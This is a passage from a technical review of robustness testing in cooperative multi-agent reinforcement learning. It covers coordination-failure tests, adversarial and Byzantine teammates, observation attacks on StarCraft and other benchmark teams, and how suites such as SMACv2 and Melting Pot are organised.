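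Li and colleagues also selected the best combination of settings by its scores on the same tests they used to report the improvement, so some of the gain is luck that would not recur with new seeds. What they call early stopping has the same problem. It saves the version of the team with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience during training, so by that sum the saved version cannot be worse than the final one. Early stopping raised robustness by 13.62 per cent on average, but an engineer can use it only by running the perturbation tests throughout training.

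The gains did not simply add up, either. Li and colleagues fitted a regression to find which settings contributed to the best combinations. A faster critic still helped, but Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE, both of which the study recommends, had negative weights.

A further experiment suggests that the gains are not all luck. Li and colleagues applied the selected settings to ERNIE, a training method from *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) that penalises a policy if its actions change much when an adversary slightly alters its observations. Robustness was 65.83 per cent higher than with ERNIE's default settings. These were new training runs with a different method, so lucky seeds cannot explain the gain, but the tasks and perturbations were the same as before.

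### How results under different perturbations correlate

The main evidence for the claim that robustness does not generalise is a table of correlations. For each pair of perturbations, Li and colleagues measured whether the teams that scored well under one also scored well under the other. Correlations were lower between different types of perturbation (observations, actions and the environment) than within a type. An analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance, gave F(2, 153) = 9.53 for robustness and 14.51 for resilience, both with p < 0.001. For perturbations of one agent versus all agents, it gave F(1, 142) = 4.36 for robustness and 7.00 for resilience, both with p < 0.05.

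The numbers in brackets depend on how many correlations went into each test, and the first test used 156. Thirteen perturbations form 78 pairs, so each pair was counted twice, once in each direction. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the F values, to about 4.7 and 7.1, which are still significant at the 5 per cent level.

The result for scope is less robust. That test used 144 values, the size of a 12-by-12 table of the perturbations that have a scope. If it also counts each pair twice, the corrected F values are about 2.1 and 3.5, and neither is significant at that level. A full table would also include each perturbation's correlation with itself, which is always 1 and counts as a pair with the same scope. The evidence that observations, actions and the environment need separate tests is therefore fairly good, but the evidence about scope is weak.

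Even a significant result would show only that some correlations are lower than others. It would not show that the different types are "uncorrelated", as Li and colleagues call them, because group averages of 0.9 and 0.6 can produce the same F value as averages of 0.4 and 0.1.

Correlation also answers a different question from transfer. Almost all the teams in the study trained without perturbations and differed only in their algorithm, settings and seed. The correlations tell a tester whether the best of these teams under action noise is likely to be among the best under observation noise. They do not tell an engineer whether training a team against action noise would help it under observation noise. An invented example with three teams shows the difference:

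| Team | Action noise, before | Observation noise, before | Action noise, after | Observation noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 90 | 70 |

"After" means after training against action noise. The correlation between the two scores is zero both before and after this training, but the training raised every team's score under observation noise by 20 points, so the robustness did transfer.

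### Training against one perturbation and testing on another

Li and colleagues cite two earlier methods in support of their claim, one of them from a paper with the same first author. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trained a team to cope when an adversary controls any one agent's actions. The 2025 study cites it as a case where policies robust to perturbed actions remain vulnerable to perturbed observations. But the 2023 paper reports that its team stayed robust when an adversary distorted one agent's observations, although it had not been trained against that attack. A different method, trained against false observations, coped with those but failed when an agent's actions changed.

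Li, Guo and colleagues explain that a false observation does harm only through the action it causes. A team that can cope with any action from one member can therefore cope with the actions caused by that member's false observations. The reverse does not hold, because a small error in an observation may never cause the worst action.

The other method, M3DDPG, trains a team against small changes to every agent's actions. In the same 2023 experiments, a single agent controlled by an adversary easily misled its teammates. This fits the claim about scope, but that agent was also disturbed far more than any agent in M3DDPG's training.

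*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares scopes more directly. Its attack first changes the action of one agent in a StarCraft battle. Over the next few steps, it attacks the teammates that would adjust most in response, so that they cannot help. The table shows the average percentage of battles won on six maps, with five seeds. All teams used QMIX, an algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team.

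| Training | Attacks on single agents | Coordinated attack on several agents |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Attacks on single agents | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Coordinated attack | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Training against attacks on single agents raised the win rate by 17.9 points under those attacks and by 19.7 points under the coordinated attack. Training against the coordinated attack raised the win rate under that attack much more, by 54 points. The team trained this way also did better under attacks on single agents than the team trained against those attacks.

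The two robust teams used different training methods, so scope may not account for the whole difference. But *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also tests its own method with different numbers of attacked teammates. On a map with eight marines, attacking three teammates after the first agent produced the most robust team. Attacking fewer made the team less robust, and attacking four disrupted learning.

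In both the 2023 and 2025 experiments, training against the broader disturbance protected the team against the narrower one, while training against the narrower one gave less protection against the broader one, or none. Robustness to perturbed observations can also carry over to changes in the environment. In a task with four traffic lights, ERNIE teams kept a steadier reward than ordinary teams when the simulator changed the speed of the cars, the flow of traffic or the layout of the roads. Teams trained with random noise instead of ERNIE's adversary did well with noisy observations but badly when the cars' speed changed. Robustness can therefore generalise, but how far depends on the training method and on which perturbation is used in training.

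Testing the stronger claim would take a table with a row for each training perturbation and a column for each test perturbation. Each cell would hold the gain over a team trained without perturbations, divided by the gain from training on the test perturbation itself, so 0 means no transfer and 1 means full transfer. In StarCraft, the transfer from single-agent perturbations to the coordinated attack is 19.7 / 54.0, or 0.36. If robustness does not generalise, most cells that combine different types or scopes would be near 0, while cells within the same type and scope would be well above 0.

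The tester would also have to set each budget so that every perturbation reduces an ordinary team's return by the same share. Otherwise a whole-team perturbation with 38 inverters would again be much stronger than a single-agent one. Using one algorithm at its default settings, the tester would need 1,260 training runs to cover 14 kinds of training (one for each of the 13 perturbations and one with none), 18 tasks and five seeds. That is fewer than the 3,060 teams in the existing study, though adversarial training takes longer per run.

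Li and colleagues already have part of one row, because they trained ERNIE teams and ordinary teams on the same tasks. Comparing the two under action noise would show whether smoother responses to observations also help against that noise, but their published comparison is between ERNIE with default settings and ERNIE with tuned settings.

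## Failures caused by the other agents' behaviour

The perturbations in the 82,620 experiments affected each team's sensors, actions or surroundings. A team can also fail when these are the same as in training, either because agents pursuing the shared goal choose incompatible actions or because one agent works against the others.

### Actions that do not fit together

Suppose two drones share a reward for covering two landing pads. Both fly well, but from one starting position both head for the left pad and leave the right one empty. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call this a coordination failure. The failure occurs because the agents' choices are incompatible, even though each agent can act well alone and takes the action it rates highest.

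The test works on teams trained with deep Q-learning. Each agent's network estimates the return to expect after each available action, called the Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Since all agents earn the same reward, their highest Q-values in a given state should roughly agree. If one agent's highest Q-value is 100 and another's is 20, at least one estimate is wrong, though perhaps only because that agent sees less of the state.

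To measure the disagreement in a state s, Gross and colleagues add up the differences over all pairs of agents, where oᵢ is what agent i observes:

D(s) = Σ over pairs i < j of | max over a of Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − max over a of Qⱼ(oⱼ, a) |

For the two agents above, D is 80. A third agent with an estimate of 60 would raise it to 160. A Q-value gap exists when D exceeds a threshold λ. The method, DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), uses the gap to choose which tests to run:

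1. Run the team from 25 random starting states and record D at the start of each episode.
2. Set λ so that 90 per cent of the recorded values lie below it.
3. Generate a new starting state and compute D, which takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation.
4. Run the episode only if D exceeds λ, then return to step 3.

About 10 per cent of random starting states should pass, but with only 25 calibration episodes, the actual share was mostly between 4 and 25 per cent.

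The starting states can come from any generator. Gross and colleagues used random sampling and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm repeatedly mixes the two starting positions with the lowest returns and slightly alters the result. When they combined it with DisQ, a starting state without a gap got the worst possible score, so the search discarded it.

### Where the gap found failures

The experiments used four environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent can send messages but cannot move, and the other must reach the correct landmark. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. Counting each team size separately gives eight configurations.

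Gross and colleagues trained a team for each configuration in two ways. In "centralised" training, the agents shared parameters and learned for 100 million steps. In "decentralised" training, each agent had its own network and learned for 100,000 steps. Neither method used a centralised critic.

An episode counted as a failure if its return was in the lowest 5 per cent of returns from random testing of the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5 per cent, or slightly more where many episodes have the same return. The table gives failure rates in per cent for 8 of the 16 combinations of configuration and training.

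| Task (agents) | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener (2) | shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Speaker Listener (2) | separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread (2) | separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3) | shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread (4) | shared | 5.0 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
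| Simple Spread (5) | separate | 5.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
| Coin Collector (2) | shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

DisQ raised the failure rate of random testing in 12 of the 16 combinations, and the increase was significant in 10. Gross and colleagues conclude that it also improves genetic search in most cases, but their failure rates show an improvement in only 8 of the 16. In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, adding DisQ lost most of the failures that genetic search had found on its own.

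DisQ is worth using when running an episode takes a lot of compute and generating a starting state takes little. With separate networks in Speaker Listener, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. Genetic search without DisQ found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes, so for a fixed number of candidate starting states, DisQ can find fewer failures in total.

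In Simple Spread with two agents, larger gaps went with worse episodes. As Gross and colleagues raised λ, the average return of the selected random tests almost always fell (rank correlations of −0.95 with a shared network and −1.00 with separate ones). They did not repeat this analysis in the other environments.

### Where it did not help

In Knight Wizard Zombies, no method changed the average return by more than 0.3 per cent. The agents' starting positions explain only 0.4 per cent of the variation in return, compared with 7 per cent in Simple Spread with two agents, so a test based only on the start can reveal little. Most failures in this game (85 per cent with a shared network and 63 per cent with separate ones) had no gap at any step.

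A gap can also open too late for a check at the start of the episode to catch it. Among the failures of the two-agent Simple Spread team with separate networks, 22 per cent had a gap at the start, 60 per cent developed one later and 18 per cent never had one. Watching D throughout the episode would catch more of these failures, since a gap appeared at some point in 82 per cent of failed episodes and 38 per cent of the others. With a shared network, where the two agents can disagree only because they observe different things, the figures were 26 and 25 per cent, so a gap during the episode did not help predict failure.

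DisQ depends on good Q-values too. After 10 million training steps, the shared-network team in Simple Spread had an average return of −193, and random testing with DisQ found failures about half as often as random testing alone. At 100 million steps, the return was −57 and DisQ helped. Its advantage also shrank as Gross and colleagues replaced shared reward with individual reward, under which agents can legitimately expect different returns. DisQ cannot test a MAPPO team because MAPPO's critic estimates the value of a state for the whole team, not the value of each agent's actions.

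Gross and colleagues use the gap between the agents' estimates to explain failures as well as to filter episodes. In one of their two examples, the agents' estimates were around −40 and differed by 4.5, just above the threshold of 3.79. The actual return was −83, so both agents overestimated it by about 40, roughly ten times the difference between them. Filtering by the gap found a bad episode, but the agents' shared error explains much more of the bad result than their disagreement does.

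### Low return does not identify the cause

The failure threshold is relative to each team's own returns, so about 5 per cent of episodes count as failures however good or bad the team is. As a rough measure of robustness, Gross and colleagues instead counted episodes with returns more than two standard deviations below the team's mean, and found between 0 and 5.6 per cent. This measure also depends on each team's own average.

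Neither threshold distinguishes a coordination failure from one agent's poor play. The right pad stays empty if both drones choose the left pad, or if one drone chooses the right pad but steers too badly to reach it, and the return may be the same. A tester could separate the two cases by rerunning the episode with each drone in turn paired with a scripted partner that always takes the free pad. If each drone then reaches its pad, the original failure came from the combination of the two drones' behaviour.

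Gross and colleagues acknowledged the problem and checked how often low returns coincided with visible coordination errors. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, the agents collided in 48 per cent of failed episodes and 22 per cent of the others. With a shared network, the figures were 22 and 16 per cent.

In Speaker Listener, the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in about 99 per cent of failed episodes, but also in 64 per cent of the others. The standard version of this task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored every message would be wrong about two-thirds of the time. This is almost exactly the overall rate, so the team apparently never learned to communicate. DisQ's most consistent gains came from this task, and they may reflect difficult layouts rather than lapses in a skill the team had learned.

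### An opponent that never stands up

Hostile behaviour was first studied in games between opponents. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had trained against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. They froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it with PPO for 20 million steps. The new blocker never learned to stand. It fell to the ground in a contorted position without touching the runner, and the runner usually fell over too. The new blocker won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker.

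The attack worked through the runner's observations, which were accurate. Gleave and colleagues showed this by replacing the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, but against a normal blocker, blinding raised the runner's losses from 47 to 78 per cent.

The adversary had found particular positions that made this runner's network choose bad actions. Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the adversaries knelt instead and won 88, 62 and 45 per cent of games against three different victims.

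The attack was much weaker when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the victim observing 15 numbers about its opponent instead of 24. A four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so either difference could explain the result.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10 per cent, but the runner then forgot how to beat a normal blocker. Mixing normal blockers into the training reduced this problem. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on both versions of the runner, new adversaries won at least as often as the first, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

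### A hostile member of the team

In *Adversarial Policies*, the attacker is the victim's known opponent, but in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), the attacker controls one member of a team and uses it to steer the others. The method rewards the attacker for influencing its teammates' actions, but doesn't count their influence on the attacker. A separate trained agent picks a target action for each teammate at every step, choosing actions that are harmful in combination.

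*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies attackers outside the team, points out that this evidence does not show whether a team fails because the hostile member misled it or because it lost a helper. In its experiments, making one member act at random sharply raised the failure rate. A test of hostile influence therefore needs a comparison with a random or absent teammate.

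In their 2023 study, Li, Guo and colleagues trained four StarCraft marines to fight three enemies, so the team could still win if an attacker took control of one marine. The hostile marine could not shoot its teammates and could do harm only by moving. Against a MADDPG team, it walked away from the battle and two marines followed, leaving one to face three enemies.

Researchers call such an agent a Byzantine teammate, after a term from distributed computing for a component that keeps running and looks healthy but behaves arbitrarily. The difficulty is that the others do not know who it is, or whether there is one. Li, Guo and colleagues model this as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a hidden type. A hostile agent has type 1 and a cooperative one type 0. The types θ stay fixed for an episode, and at most one agent is hostile. Each cooperative agent uses its history of observations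 and actions, H, to estimate the probability of each combination of types, and the team aims to:

maximise over π: E over θ drawn from p(θ | H) of [ min over π̂ of V_θ ]

Here π̂ is the hostile agent's policy and V_θ is the expected return when the types are θ. Earlier methods used the starting probabilities p(θ) and did not update them as evidence came in.

Updating beliefs about whether a partner is hostile matters in the simplest task, where two agents play 100 rounds and must choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. Suppose each success earns one point. In training, neither agent is hostile half of the time, and each agent is the hostile one a quarter of the time. A cooperative agent therefore starts with a one-third probability (0.25 / 0.75) that its partner is hostile.

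| Strategy | Return with a cooperative partner | Return with a hostile partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play the agreed action | 100 | 0 | 66.7 |
| Always play at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Play the agreed action, then at random after the first mismatch | 100 | 49.5 | 83.2 |

An agent that doesn't update its beliefs about its partner does better to trust it, but a hostile partner then ruins every round. An agent that trusts its partner until the first mismatch loses only one round to a partner that is hostile from the start. This strategy assumes that a cooperative partner never makes mistakes. If cooperative partners can make mistakes, the agent should weigh each mismatch as evidence instead of giving up at the first one.

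Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as an episode gets longer, their solution does at least as well as one with fixed probabilities, because the estimate converges on the true types. Their StarCraft episodes last at most 200 steps, so the proof does not show that agents learn the types in time. The exact calculation would require each agent to know its teammates' policies, so a recurrent neural network estimates the probabilities instead.

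Each trained team was frozen, and a new attacker was trained against it, taking over each member in turn. The proposed method did about as well as a version given the true types. Its average return across tests with hostile teammates, random teammates, noisy observations and attackers trained on other teams was higher than the baselines' by 5.8 per cent in the matching game, 5.9 per cent in a food-gathering task and 25.5 per cent in StarCraft.

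### When a hidden attacker leaves no evidence

Belief updating works only if a hostile agent's behaviour reveals that it is hostile. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team whose central controller plans every agent's action. An unknown, fixed group of agents sees the plan and can replace its own actions. The controller observes the rewards and the resulting states, but does not learn which agents changed their actions or how.

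An example shows why this can be impossible to solve. Suppose the controller chooses between plans A and B, and both earn 0.5 as long as the compromised agent behaves well. In one possible world, that agent could reduce A to 0 but cannot affect B. In the other, it could reduce B to 0 but cannot affect A. While the agent behaves well, the two worlds produce identical data, so the controller cannot tell which plan is safe. In at least one of the worlds, its choices over K episodes must fall short of the best guaranteed return by a total of at least K/4, although the rewards it collects show no shortfall.

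Sun and Wang prove a general version of this result, in which the total shortfall has two parts. Under their learning algorithm, the first part grows only with the square root of K. The second is the difference between what the attacker actually did and the worst it could have done, and no algorithm can remove it using public feedback alone. A long record of uneventful operation is therefore little evidence of what a compromised agent could do, so the tester has to play the attacker.

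The best defence also depends on what the attacker sees. In the matching game, random play guarantees half the points because both agents choose at the same time. An attacker that saw the other agent's choice first could spoil every round, even against random play. Sun and Wang show that the best team policy needs no randomness if the attacker sees the plan, but may need it if the attacker cannot. Their algorithm is far from practical for large teams because its guarantee weakens as the number of joint actions grows, and ten agents with five actions each have 9.8 million joint actions.

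Other researchers try to identify the hostile agents. In *BARD-MARL* (2026), each agent controls the traffic signals at one junction and receives information from its neighbours. The method gives every agent a suspicion score, flags the agents with the highest scores and can then cut the communication links to them. In the controlled experiments, the number of agents flagged depends on an assumed share of compromised agents, and an operator would rarely know the real share. Cutting a link stops the misleading messages, but a compromised agent still controls its own lights and can send a queue of cars to neighbouring junctions.

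### Attacks with little access to the team

Gleave and colleagues could play against their victim as often as they liked. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) study how much harm an attacker can do with much less access. Their attacker changes the agents' observations, but the aim is to make the agents disagree. For example, if two agents must catch a moving target together, the attacker only needs to make each see the target in a different place.

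One attack, Misalign, has access to the agents' observations but not their actions, rewards or networks. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others, then looks for small changes to the observations that make the prediction as wrong as possible. The other attack, Hadamard, has access to none of this information. It adds a fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's observation, with orthogonal patterns for different agents. With two agents and two coordinates, one agent sees the target shifted by (ε, ε) and the other by (ε, −ε).

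Andam and colleagues compared these attacks with one that imitates the team's policy from recorded observations and actions. On 6 of 10 food-gathering tasks, Misalign or Hadamard did at least as much harm as the imitation attack while using less information. Misalign needed as few as 1,000 steps of recorded observations. Hadamard beat random noise throughout the food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but only barely in several StarCraft battles. When Misalign targeted only some agents, it stayed effective as long as they made up at least half the team.

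Return can also understate the damage, because a team may still finish its task but take longer. In one food-gathering task where all agents must act together, Misalign at ε = 0.25 made episodes 189 per cent longer.

### Why a single-agent test produces neither failure

When the other agents' policies are fixed, agent i faces an ordinary decision process. Its dynamics combine the physics with the others' behaviour:

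Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The symbol a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and π₋ᵢ for their policies, written as if those agents observed the whole state. A test with one agent has no π₋ᵢ. When tested alone, each drone flies to the left pad and passes. The failure occurs only when both policies act from the same starting state, so adding noise or changing friction in the two separate tests would not reveal it.

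Single-agent tests also leave out hostile agents, which amount to a change in π₋ᵢ, the other agents' policies. In principle, a tester could include a hostile agent as a change in the dynamics. Sun and Wang prove that their hidden attacker is exactly equivalent to a set of possible dynamics, where the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and planned action. But to build that set, the tester has to work out what the other agents could do, and varying mass or friction does not cover it.

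Testing a policy with other agents can still miss failures if those agents are poorly chosen. Some multi-agent suites score policies with unfamiliar partners, which can reveal habits that work only with the original team. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a runner coped with random and motionless blockers but lost to one trained specifically to beat it. Training that blocker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

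## How multi-agent suites are organised

Melting Pot, a suite from DeepMind, tests policies with partners they did not encounter in training. Between tasks, Multi-Agent MuJoCo varies how several agents share control of one robot, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and its successor SMACv2 vary the battle a team has to win, and MARL-BattleGrounds, a 2026 suite of team fights, varies the map. For robustness, what is new to the agents in the standard test matters more than what varies between tasks.

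| Suite | What differs between tasks | What is new in the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo | The robot and the division of its joints | Nothing |
| SMAC | Unit types, numbers and terrain | Nothing |
| SMACv2 | Unit types, numbers | Fresh random battles of the same kind |
| Melting Pot | The game and the other players | The other players |
| MARL-BattleGrounds | The map | The map |

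### One robot, several agents

*FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) introduced Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a suite built from standard single-robot tasks. The suite represents each robot as a graph, with joints as points and body segments as the lines between them, and splits the graph into one piece per agent. A task's name gives the number of agents, followed by the number of joints per agent.

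The four-legged ant has eight joints, a hip and an ankle in each leg. In Ant 2x4, one agent controls the two front legs and the other the two back legs. In Ant 2x4d, each agent controls two diagonally opposite legs, and Ant 4x2 has one agent per leg. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with two legs, each with a thigh, shin and foot joint. HalfCheetah 2x3 has one agent per leg, and HalfCheetah 6x1 has one per joint.

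The Farama Foundation's *MaMuJoCo (Multi-Agent MuJoCo)* documents the maintained version, in which a setting controls how many joints away an agent can observe. The default is 1. In Ant 2x4, the front agent sees the positions and speeds of the torso and its own four joints. All four hips attach to the torso, so the back hips count as neighbours and the front agent sees their positions too, but not their speeds. It sees nothing about the back ankles. In HalfCheetah 6x1, the agent at the back foot sees the position of the back shin and nothing about the other four joints.

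Peng and colleagues justify splitting a single robot among several agents on the grounds that signals inside a real robot can be late, limited or noisy, and they want policies that keep working when a channel fails. But no channel fails in the standard tasks. Information about distant joints is missing throughout training and testing, so the agents learn to do without it. A robustness test would remove information that the agents learned to use, for example by freezing the front agent's reading of the back hips halfway through an episode. A tester can also disturb the torques or change the robot's mass, as with a single agent.

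How a robot's motors are split among agents affects how strong a robustness test is. Disturbing one agent affects half the motors in HalfCheetah 2x3 but only a sixth of them in HalfCheetah 6x1, so results for "one disturbed agent" are not comparable between the two. Changing the split is not itself a robustness test, because a policy trained to output four torques in Ant 2x4 cannot run in Ant 4x2, where each agent outputs only two.

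In the suite, a single agent can also control the same robot as the team, for the same reward. The maintained version has functions that convert the team's actions into the single agent's action and back, so a tester can apply the same disturbance to both and measure how much of the fragility comes from dividing control among several agents.

Testers also need to check which version they are using, because scores under the same name can come from different tasks. According to the version history on the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page, the original code for Ant 2x4d did not pair diagonal legs, and the agents could not observe the torso. The *Half Cheetah* page labels agent 0 in the 2x3 split "front leg" but lists back-leg joints for it, so the joint names are a better guide for disturbing a particular leg.

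### StarCraft battles that a blind team can win

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a suite of 14 battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent can see units up to a distance of 9 and shoot them up to a distance of 6. It observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in sight. A teammate out of sight looks the same as a dead one. The team earns reward for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning, and its score is the percentage of battles won.

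In the battle 3s_vs_5z, three stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five zealots, which fight hand to hand. The stalkers lose if the zealots reach them. They have to use a tactic players call kiting, in which they retreat, stop to fire and retreat again, so that the zealots keep chasing without doing much damage.

The unit types and starting positions in each SMAC battle are the same in every episode. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents need to see the battlefield. They trained teams with MAPPO and QMIX in which each agent observed only the time step and its own identity number, so it could learn only which action to take at each step. On at least four maps, these blind MAPPO teams did as well as teams with full observations. On others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did much worse but still won often. On all but four maps, at least one of the algorithms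 learned a good blind policy. At least one did so on 3s_vs_5z, which suggests that agents can kite largely from memory.

This is possible because a battle with a fixed start and almost no chance events plays out the same way each time, so a sequence of actions that wins once will usually win again.

Blind teams have the same win rate at any level of observation noise, so they would appear perfectly robust in an observation test, although they would probably lose if the enemy started somewhere else. A small drop in win rate under observation noise in SMAC is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the tester also shows that the team uses its observations.

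Ellis and colleagues also measured how much a trained QMIX team's value estimates depend on what the agents observe. They trained a model to predict the estimates, once with all the observations and once with none. Hiding the observations raised the error by at most 7 per cent of the average estimate on any SMAC map they tested, and by at least 12 per cent on every SMACv2 map.

SMACv2 changes SMAC by drawing the unit types at random for each battle, randomising the starting positions, and giving each unit type its real sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range of 2. In "reflect" battles, the team starts at random positions on one side and the enemy's positions mirror them. In "surround" battles, the team starts in the centre with enemies along the diagonals. With these changes, a blind MAPPO team could not learn a good policy on any map, including maps where ordinary QMIX and MAPPO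 teams won often.

Random starts partly test robustness, because a team faces battles it has not seen before. But SMACv2 draws training and test battles from the same distribution, so the team has had a chance to adapt to it. A tester could make the test harder by training on reflect battles and testing on surround battles, or by changing the mix of unit types after training. SMACv2 has a programming interface for defining such distributions.

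Ellis and colleagues also built a version with missing observations. The first agent to see an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each other agent has probability p of being able to see that enemy, and otherwise never sees it in that battle. At p = 1, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several maps. At p = 0 they did badly, and p = 0.5 was about as hard. This is effectively an observation perturbation, present during both training and testing.

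SMAC also normally gives each agent a list of its available actions, which reveals the enemies within shooting range. In the experiment, hiding enemies from the agents made little difference while they had this list, so Ellis and colleagues removed it. If a tester adds noise to SMAC observations but leaves the list intact, the agents still get accurate information about the most important enemies.

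Results labelled "SMACv2" do not always include all of the benchmark's randomness. *From Explicit Communication to Tacit Cooperation* (2023) reports experiments without random unit types, because random types make it hard for agents to settle on a stable way of communicating. In *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026), a method that did well on SMAC did not do as well on SMACv2. The paper attributes this to SMAC's fixed battles suiting the method, but the method's SMACv2 runs were also far shorter than the baselines' runs, so the comparison cannot show which factor was responsible.

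### New partners in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a suite in which each test combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the game world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents, called bots, that the designers trained separately. Researchers may train their own agents in the substrate for as long as they like, but never with the bots. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 tests, with two to sixteen players.

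In the substrate Clean Up, players earn reward by harvesting berries. The berries stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, but players get no direct reward for cleaning it. One kind of bot cleans only while others are cleaning. If two agents that trained with partners who always did the cleaning join five of these bots, nobody starts to clean, the berries run out, and both agents earn little. This test changes only the other players and keeps the agents' sensors, motors and surroundings the same as in training.

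The score is the average return of the m agents under test, leaving out the bots:

score = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over the tested agents

The score is the average return of the two agents and excludes the bots' returns, so if the agents earn 30 and 50, the score is 40. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the bots' returns separately, since a policy can do well at their expense.

Some tests put a few of the agents under test among many bots, to see whether they can pick up the majority's habits. Others put a few bots among many of the agents under test. In "universalisation" tests, every player is a copy of the same policy, which can reveal a team that depends on a fixed division of labour. In a game where players run two chemical reaction cycles, agents trained with an algorithm called OPRE did well with their training partners and with bots, but badly with copies of themselves, because some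 had learned roles that relied on others doing the rest.

Good training scores did not always carry over to new partners. In a version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates too, two algorithms reached similar training scores whether agents were rewarded individually or shared their reward. When tested with bots, the agents trained on shared reward scored closer to random play than those rewarded individually. The shared-reward agents had learned only to cooperate, so bots that did not cooperate could exploit them. In Clean Up, by contrast, only agents trained on shared reward did significantly better than random.

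Playing with new partners is a mild robustness test. Melting Pot's designers trained its bots to play particular roles, not to make the tested agents fail, so a good score is little evidence of how an agent would perform against a hostile one, such as Gleave and colleagues' trained blocker. Scores are also relative, with 0 for the worst agent in the comparison and 1 for the best. In the cooking games, no agent beat random play even in training, so the tests there could not show whether new partners disrupt a learned skill.

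A tester could add other perturbations, such as by corrupting the 88-by-88-pixel images that the agents see. But not every study that uses Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept that protocol, while the experiments in *CoDreamer* (2024) used four of its games without the bots, so they measured only performance with familiar partners.

### Simultaneous and turn-based interfaces

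Most of these suites can share training code because they have similar interfaces. PettingZoo is a library that provides a standard interface and a collection of games, including chess, poker and Atari titles. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) lists its two forms, Parallel and Agent-Environment-Cycle. In the Parallel form, all agents act at once, and the program passes their actions in a dictionary with one entry per agent. For Ant 2x4, a step looks like this:

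```
actions = {"agent_0": front_torques, "agent_1": back_torques}
observations, rewards, terminations, truncations, infos = env.step(actions)
```

Each returned value is also a dictionary, so `observations["agent_0"]` is what the front agent sees and `rewards["agent_0"]` is its reward. A tester can therefore disturb one agent by adding noise to its entry, or the whole team by adding noise to every entry.

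In the Agent-Environment-Cycle form, agents take turns. The program collects one agent's latest observation and reward, sends that agent's action to the environment and moves on to the next agent. This suits chess, where a player must see the opponent's move before choosing their own. Multi-Agent MuJoCo supports both forms, although its agents act simultaneously.

The interface can accidentally make an adversary too strong. In the Parallel form, the program collects every agent's action in a dictionary before the environment steps. An adversary that reads the whole dictionary knows its teammates' actions in advance, as the attacker does in Sun and Wang's model. If a real faulty teammate would not have that information, the adversary should see only its own observation.

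### Faster simulators and the newest suites

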